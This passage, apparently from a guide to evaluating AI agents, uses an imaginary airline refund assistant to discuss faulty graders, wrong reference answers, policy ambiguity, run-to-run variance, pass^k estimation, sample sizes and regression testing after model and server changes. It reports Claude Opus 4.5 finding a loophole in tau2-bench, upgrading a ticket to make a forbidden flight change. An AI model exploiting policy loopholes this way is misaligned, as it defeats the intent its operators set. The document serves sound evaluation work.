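This is partly because most conversations were compliant, so a rule that never finds a violation agrees with people most of the time. Its sensitivity is zero, so it is useless to the airline despite its score. The gap could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the "always compliant" score is 0.591 to 0.776.

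The graders were also poorly suited to the question. The reference comparison and the simple rule check changes to records, so they can miss policy violations that don't involve a wrong change. The small judge was too lenient. It passed 92% of the conversations that failed the reference comparison, and giving it the policy made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict when given the policy. It failed all 11 conversations in which people had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change, but also 40 of the 55 that people had judged entirely correct.

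Finally, people found compliance hard to judge. After a meeting to clarify the criterion, Im and the colleague agreed on 74% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.31. A grader can't reliably match human labels if the labelers often disagree.

The small judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the reference comparison on only 56.2%, so its consistency was no sign of accuracy. It passed all 11 conversations with forbidden changes, all of which the simple rule caught. However, the rule missed 25 cases in which the agent was right to make a change but got the content or timing wrong, so it can't replace a full check of the records.

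The two labellers worked for the same company, and all the judges came from OpenAI, so the results might differ with other labels or judges. Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events, much like the rule cards in CXBench.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A working grader may still reject a good answer because the reference answer is wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether systems can apply written rules. One tax benchmark's reference program did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative number, so in one case it calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 reference answers and cut Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 correct answers to 4.

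The code that compares an answer with the reference can be wrong too. Another tax test deleted decimal points before reading the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, although the answers hadn't changed.

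Graders can also accept bad answers. In one office task, an agent has to tell managers what some equipment costs and whether their budgets cover it. Xiao and Cai found that replies with the right totals got full marks even when they were wrong about whether the budgets covered the cost. Xiao and Cai chose which benchmarks and cases to inspect, so their findings don't show how common such errors are.

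Repairs to a test can change a model's score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, most of the increase came from a different harness, which raised the score to 78%. The developers then raised it to 95% by accepting eight answers that the grader had wrongly rejected and removing one impossible task. For example, the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

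When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, so few agents got far enough to expose these errors. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes every grader. If a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

### When the policy has more than one reading

The loophole that Opus 4.5 found in tau2-bench involved two rules that were each clear on their own. Passengers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can change their cabin class, and tickets in other classes allow flight changes. The model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, but the reference answer was a refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's report that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly stated the intent to prevent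 every route to a change.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that gaps or ambiguities like this affected 7 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of trials on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while two other models' success rates were only about 5 points lower on the seven than on the rest. Cao argues that if the tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have fallen least. However, GPT-5's 32% comes from only 28 trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

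The retail policy also had two ambiguities, but neither affected a result because the tools rejected the disputed actions. The airline could likewise enforce one reading of a rule by having its refund tool reject actions that violate that reading.

The benchmark's next version, tau3-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the same upgrade loophole, but the new reference answers allow it in one and forbid it in the other. A sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones that raise the same question.

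### Whether to rewrite the requirement first

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If they don't, one response is to treat the requirement as the problem and rewrite it before scoring anything. Suppose an airline's policy says that flexible tickets are refundable until departure. If a flight is three hours late and a customer cancels after the scheduled time, one specialist may approve the refund and another refuse it. A grader can't settle this disagreement, so the airline has to decide whether "departure" means the scheduled time or the actual one.

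Good evidence supports doing this early. Cao found all 17 loopholes in the two policies by reading them, before looking at any agent's behaviour. In *RubricBench* (2026), even people struggled to judge answers well when they had to follow poor rubrics written by a model. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) ran a small trial of its scoring and resolved discrepancies by rewording the rubric, without changing the reference scores.

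But clearer wording can make graders agree with each other even when their verdicts are wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five LLM judges disagreed most, without using human labels. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with the experts did not improve. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Without human labels, the model could settle on one reading of a criterion, but not reliably the one the experts intended. The airline should therefore have the person responsible for the refund policy decide what the policy means.

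Rewriting a criterion can also change what a test measures. To make compliance easier to judge, Im and the colleague agreed to consider only how things stood at the end of the conversation, so mistakes that the agent later corrected no longer counted. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa barely changed. If the airline adopted that criterion, an assistant that briefly showed a customer someone else's booking might count as compliant because it apologised.

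The airline should ask the specialists why they disagreed before it rewrites anything. If one overlooked the booking date, only the label needs correcting. If they read a clause differently, the policy's owner should settle its meaning, and the specialists should then relabel every case it affects. Some disagreements will remain, such as whether a message to a bereaved customer was warm enough. The airline can record both verdicts for these cases and accept either one from the judge.

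## How many test runs are enough

Even if the imaginary airline's graders never made a mistake, its assistant could pass a refund case today and fail it tomorrow. The airline therefore has to decide how many trials to run and how to spread them across cases.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The serving software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

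In practice, a model set to temperature zero often doesn't give the same answer each time it gets the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

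The same prompt can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, other people's requests can slightly alter the probabilities behind an answer. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is selected, and all later text depends on that token.

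The researchers rewrote the calculations to run in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Repeatable answers help engineers reproduce a fault, but they don't make a product more reliable, because a customer who adds a comma to the prompt may still get a different answer.

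Agents vary more visibly because each step depends on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation. A developer who reports a gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be reporting noise.

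Scores on a single task can vary much more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Repeating a test doesn't remove every source of error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. A team that always tests on an underpowered machine will get the same misleading result however often it repeats the test.

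### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a product passes a task with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *k* trials fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The chance that all *k* trials succeed is

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

With one trial, the chance of at least one success and the chance that every trial succeeds both equal *p*, but the gap between them widens as the number of trials, *k*, grows. If *p* is 0.95, the chance of at least one success in eight trials is almost exactly 1, while the chance of eight straight successes is 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If eight customers bring the airline's assistant the same request, it has about a one-in-three chance of mishandling at least one of them.

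pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and keep one that works. A coding assistant can write five versions of a function and run the project's tests on each. Two conditions have to hold: something must identify the good attempt, and the failed ones must do no harm. Neither holds for refunds, because the customer sees only one attempt and a failed one may have paid the wrong person. Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents for this reason, since their users expect reliable behaviour every time.

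A product's apparent quality can change greatly depending on whether it must solve a task once or in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that one strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that as *k* grows, pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts, approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success.

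### Why an average can't be raised to a power

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of passing three trials in a row. This formula, *p*ᵏ, is correct for a single task or for a set of tasks that all have the same success rate, but not for a typical test set, in which some tasks are easier than others.

Suppose the assistant always passes half of the airline's cases and passes the other half 50% of the time. Its average is 75%, but its pass^3 is

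(1³ + 0.5³)/2 = (1 + 0.125)/2 = 56%.

Raising the average success rate to the power k always underestimates pass^k when success rates differ between cases, because the failures cluster in the hard ones. For the same reason, calculating pass@k from the average gives too high a figure, here 98% instead of 94%. The error can be large in practice. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, whereas 0.635⁵ is 10%.

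The airline should therefore calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. If a case passes *c* of *n* trials, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial passed:

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With 8 passes in 10 trials, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%.

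Cubing the observed rate instead, which gives 0.8³ or 51%, overestimates pass^3 on average. The bias is largest with few trials. For example, a case with a true success rate of 50% has a pass^3 of 12.5%. With a single trial, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and cubing leaves both unchanged, so the estimate averages 50%.

The standard estimate of pass^k needs at least *k* trials of each task. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extrapolate from fewer trials by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across all tasks and calculating pass^k from the curve. When they used 10 trials per task to estimate pass^60, the average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 when they raised each task's observed success rate to the 60th power. The method can't make up for a small test set. With 30 tasks and five trials each, its 95% confidence intervals were 25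 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimate whenever there are enough trials.

### More cases or more repeats

The airline can spend 400 trials on 400 different cases or on 20 cases repeated 20 times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why these aren't equivalent. If *M* cases each get *N* trials, the variance of the average score is

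(*τ*² + *v*/*N*)/*M*,

where *τ*² is the variance in true success rates between cases and *v* is the average variance between trials of the same case. Extra repeats shrink only the second part, while extra cases shrink both.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. (An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value.) Wrongly treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, which would be about right for 400 different tasks run once each.

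These figures concern how well the product would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the airline cares only about its score on those 20 cases, the differences between cases no longer matter, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. But customers will bring requests that aren't on the list, so the larger figure is usually the relevant one.

Repeats are still worthwhile when cases take a lot of effort to write or when a team needs to know how often one important case fails. Most of the benefit comes from the first few, since five trials per case remove 80% of the variance caused by differences between trials and ten remove 90%.

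### What a clean result rules out

Now suppose the assistant handles 300 refund requests without a wrong payment. The true failure rate, *q*, may still be above zero. As with a red team that finds nothing, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *q*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᑫ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *nq* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

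| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result | Wrong payments per 100,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one wrong payment in 300 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.6%. The usual standard error formula doesn't help when every trial passes, because it gives zero, which, as Milletarì and Kundu note, doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero.

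The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the requests customers will send. If the airline runs one refund case 300 times, it learns only about that case. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add that such evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. When a prompt, tool or model changes, the team has to retest whatever the change could affect. They also warn against multiplying failure rates when several agents share a model, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases. If the airline's assistant makes a wrong payment in 5% of cases and a second copy of the model misses 5% of errors, multiplying the rates suggests that a wrong payment gets through in 0.25% of cases, but the real rate could be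 much higher.

### How many cases it takes to detect a small decline

Suppose the current assistant passes 90% of cases and the airline wants to know whether a new version has fallen to 87%. It tests each version on *n* different cases. The variance of the difference between the two observed rates is

(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13)/*n* = 0.2031/*n*.

The airline wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. That adds 0.84 standard errors, so the true difference of 0.03 must be 2.80 standard errors:

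0.03 = 2.80 × √(0.2031/*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 1,770.

The number depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Fall in pass rate | Independent cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | About 30 |
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 90% to 87% | About 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | About 14,750 |

Anthropic advises that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a good start. Early in development, changes tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. A mature product needs far more tasks, because most changes move its score by only a few points.

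The airline needs fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones. Hard cases then lower both scores equally, and only the cases on which the versions disagree add noise to the comparison. Suppose 5% of all cases pass on the old version but fail on the new one, and 2% do the reverse. The net fall is still 3 points, but about 600 cases are enough. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on the same 104 banking tasks before and after extra training. Its success rate rose by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the two versions had been tested on different tasks, it would have been about 4.5 points.

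Related cases provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the airline writes ten wordings of each of 177 requests, for 1,770 cases. When cases come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average result grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten wordings per request and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,770 cases provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. A shared test environment can also link results, as in Anthropic's example of several trials that fail because the same machine runs short of memory.

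### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study whose rewording test appeared earlier, is the most detailed attempt to track reliability across models. Rabanser and colleagues first published it in February 2026 and later extended it. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

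| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, use the same types of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
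| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers measure whether results agree by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that passed. A task that passes all five of its runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. A task that passes three of five scores 0.04. The researchers wanted to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent can be consistent even if it fails most tasks. Their overall score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

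The updated version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better and broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The most common violations in the airline tasks were incorrect charges and refunds.

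The study used one harness per benchmark and had a language model judge safety, which limits these conclusions. Twenty-six tasks are also too few to detect small differences between models. Even if each task is repeated many times, the standard error of the average success rate can approach 10 points when that average is used to predict performance on other tasks.

In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons they could be wrong, including that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running any experiments. They later corrected an error in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency, so the post's range of 30% to 75% may no longer hold.

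Even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms. If it kept rising at a constant rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Milletarì and Kundu's work gives some reason for optimism, because extra training raised their model's success rate on a single attempt by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business settings they tested. The share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that the training mainly made it succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

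The remaining objection is that agents may become reliable once they are accurate enough, and the consistency formula partly supports this. An agent with 70% average accuracy can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.16 to 1, but at 95% the lowest possible score is 0.81. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. At 70% accuracy, it matters a great deal whether an agent always fails the same 30% of tasks, which a company could route to employees, or fails unpredictably.

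They estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. By the 3/*n* rule, the airline would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to demonstrate 99.9% accuracy, and about 300,000 to demonstrate 99.999%.

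## Regression testing when a model, prompt or server changes

The imaginary airline moves its assistant to a newer model, and the pass rate on its test cases rises from 90% to 92%. Even so, a refund that worked last week may now fail for some customers. An average can hide such regressions because gains on other cases offset them.

### How a better average hides lost cases

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. If the airline runs the same 1,000 cases on both versions, it can find the negative flips by comparing the two results for each case.

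| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that become wrong:

negative flip rate = 40/900 = 4.4%.

Some papers calculate it differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the term, divides by all 1,000 cases, which gives 4.0% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds negative flip impact, the share of the new version's errors that occur on cases the old version got right. Here it is 40/80, or half.

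McNemar's test checks whether the overall gain could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 cases on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 100 cases would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The test statistic is

(60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4.0.

If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 4.6% of the time by this formula, or 5.7% by an exact calculation, so the evidence that the new version is better is borderline. The test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains. With 50 of each, it would show no difference, even though 50 cases had broken.

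Some flips are noise. If both versions pass a case 90% of the time, there is a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance that the old version passes and the new one fails. A thousand such cases, run once on each version, would produce about 90 apparent losses and 90 apparent gains even if nothing had changed. Most real cases are less uncertain, so the airline should measure its own noise by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs.

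### Losses in real upgrades

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, to separate real changes between versions from noise. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels at random and repeated the procedure, they found essentially no changes.

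| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

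Every upgrade had reliable losses on every benchmark, even where the average score rose. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which these models sometimes failed, so the airline would probably see a smaller share of such losses on its everyday requests.

The 3.9-point fall in instruction following shrank to 0.04 when the grader ignored surface formatting. A change of format can stop a refund if the airline's code reads the amount from the assistant's reply, but it may do no harm if only a customer reads the reply. The airline therefore has to count flips by its own standard for passing.

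Xu and Wu also checked what a team would learn from running each question once. Single trials showed 175 apparent losses, half of which weren't reliable, and revealed only 87 of the 202 reliable losses.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found much the same with small open models. Single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and a quarter of the changes they flagged weren't reliable. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics and got worse in law. A team should therefore group its flips by type of request. It also can't rely on another company's list of broken cases, because the questions whose results changed in one model family were almost unrelated to those whose results changed in the other.

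Replacing the search component can cause regressions too. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) compared BM25, an established keyword search method, with three newer methods. On one set of 3,452 questions, BM25 found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 1,600 questions, and E5, one of the newer methods, found one for 2,959. But E5 failed on 63 of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. On a set of financial questions, the newer methods failed on 9% to 12% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. A lost passage doesn't always spoil the answer, and *RAGFlip* tested the effect on answers only in a limited experiment.

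Merging the two rankings cut E5's losses from 63 to 12, but it also cut the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. A team that tries to eliminate negative flips can give up far more improvements than the number of losses it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the lost cases concern payments, but not if they concern seat colours.

### Whether a team can predict which cases will break

If a product could detect likely regressions as requests arrived, it could send those requests to the old model or to an employee. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether this is possible, using six updates to open models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

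Among the five updates studied most closely, the flip rate was lowest, at 2.6%, for the change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school mathematics, and highest, at 55.2%, for a minor Mistral update on harder mathematics. Average accuracy in the Mistral case still rose by 1.8 points.

Sheng and Lu started with the new model's confidence and measured whether adding another signal made it easier to tell flips from cases that stayed correct. Some of the signals they tried come from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer, the gap between its two leading options, and how widely its attention is spread over the text. Others compare the two versions, such as the difference in the probability they assign to the same answer or how far their internal representations have moved.

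On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was usually enough. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often, but not for every update. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence measures a multiple-choice answer directly because the answer is one decision, whereas a program can be fluent and confident throughout and still fail because of one line. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

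On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, 82% to 85% of the time the new model's confidence ranked a flip, where a correct answer became wrong, as riskier than a case that stayed correct. But this assumes the team already knows which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where chance is 50%. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internals, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials. For now, the airline has to run its own cases on both versions to find the flips.

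### Anthropic's server faults of 2025

Claude regressed in August and September 2025 without a new model, because Anthropic had introduced three server faults within about three weeks.

| Fault | Introduced | What went wrong | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of a million tokens | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A speed optimisation sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 2 September |
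| Compiler bug | 25 August | A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | 4 to 12 September |

Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to have the next one misrouted too. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Anthropic didn't publish shares for the other two faults.

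The compiler bug went back further, to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because the software occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

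Anthropic's normal checks included benchmarks, safety and performance tests, spot checks by engineers, and release to a small group first. A small fault could still get past them. If misrouting raised the failure rate from 10% to 50% on the 0.8% of requests it affected at first, the average pass rate would fall by only 0.8% × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test set to detect. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

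User complaints were hard to interpret because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had made the misrouting worse.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the fast token search with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

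### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

Anthropic traced the spring 2026 regressions in Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. Because these changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like one broad, erratic decline.

Before Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence with much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic wrongly judged that users would prefer the shorter delays. Users could raise the setting themselves, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

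The caching bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug kept discarding Claude's reasoning. Each discard also prevented the system from reusing stored parts of the prompt, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how reasoning was displayed, which inadvertently suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

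Anthropic introduced the length limit on 16 April with its new model Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction capped final replies at 100 words and text between tool calls at 25 words. It also applied to older models that didn't have this tendency. A broader evaluation showed the 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which led Anthropic to withdraw the limit on 20 April.

Users had been complaining for weeks by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that many felt the company hadn't told them about the lower default. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had announced it. Nolan also describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, which found that from late February Claude read fewer files before editing. Cherny disputed her interpretation of the data. The earliest of the three changes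 dates from 4 March, so they can't explain a decline that began in February.

To prevent similar failures, Anthropic will have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue to test individual lines, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Changes that might trade intelligence for something else will get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it.

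### What should trigger the tests

Zhou recommends automatically running a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases, after a change to the model or its supplier, the prompt templates, the search ranking method, or a large part of the document collection. Anthropic's experience adds several more triggers.

| What changes | What the airline should rerun |
|---|---|
| Model version | The whole suite |
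| A line of the system prompt | The whole suite, on every model in use |
| Reasoning effort | The whole suite, with extra hard cases and a record of cost and delay |
| Documents or search method | Retrieval cases, then the answers that depend on them |
| Memory or session code | Long conversations, including some that resume after a pause |
| Servers, routing or compilers | A small set of cases, repeated continuously on every type of server |
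| Removal of an old workaround | The cases that led to the workaround, and the whole suite |

The LLM judge can regress as well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer models misjudged some search results that their predecessors had judged correctly, and that how often this happened depended heavily on the judge's prompt. The airline should update its assistant and its judge separately so that it can tell which update caused a test result to flip.

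### Why tests must run on the production build

A test on a developer's copy can miss a fault that every customer encounters. The airline should therefore test with the same build, prompts, settings and model servers that its customers use, while keeping the booking system isolated. It should record the version of every component with each result, because otherwise it can't tell which change caused a failure.

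Sticky routing can cause tests to miss a faulty server if they all run in one session. Suppose one server in 100 is faulty. If the airline sends 300 requests in separate sessions and the router spreads them at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one reaches the faulty server. If it sends all 300 in one session and they all go to the same server, the chance is only 1%. A request may also reach the faulty server without triggering an intermittent fault, so the airline should compare results between servers when its supplier makes that possible.

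### Which cases enter and leave the suite

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which measured negative flips in language software, suggests building a suite from critical use cases. Zhou would combine cases from tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias with past failures. The airline would therefore include a few cases for each important refund rule, confirmed production failure and successful attack. It could also draw on incidents elsewhere, such as Anthropic's, by resuming a refund conversation after an hour, checking English replies for stray characters, and including a complicated booking that can't be explained in 100 words.

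The airline should remove a test case when the policy behind it no longer applies, when the feature it tests is gone, or when another case tests the same thing. It shouldn't delete a case just because it always passes, since an old fault can return, but it can run that case less often. Nobody should remove a case just because the new version fails it, so each removal needs a written reason and the approval of someone who isn't responsible for the release. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that these data sets need the same upkeep as production code, and that teams should keep a version history of their prompts.

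A suite also needs rules for interpreting its results. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write down how a model must behave, group their tests by risk, and hold an update for review if any group falls below its threshold, even if other groups improve. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations.

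Chishti and colleagues' evidence is preliminary. They tested seven Claude models by hand through the web interface, using 25 prompts with three to five runs each. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, while structured data varied more. One function passed all its tests one day and failed one test the next. They took this as a sign of a hidden server change, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain it. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and could not measure how much behaviour their prompts covered.

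### Testing a prompt by removing lines

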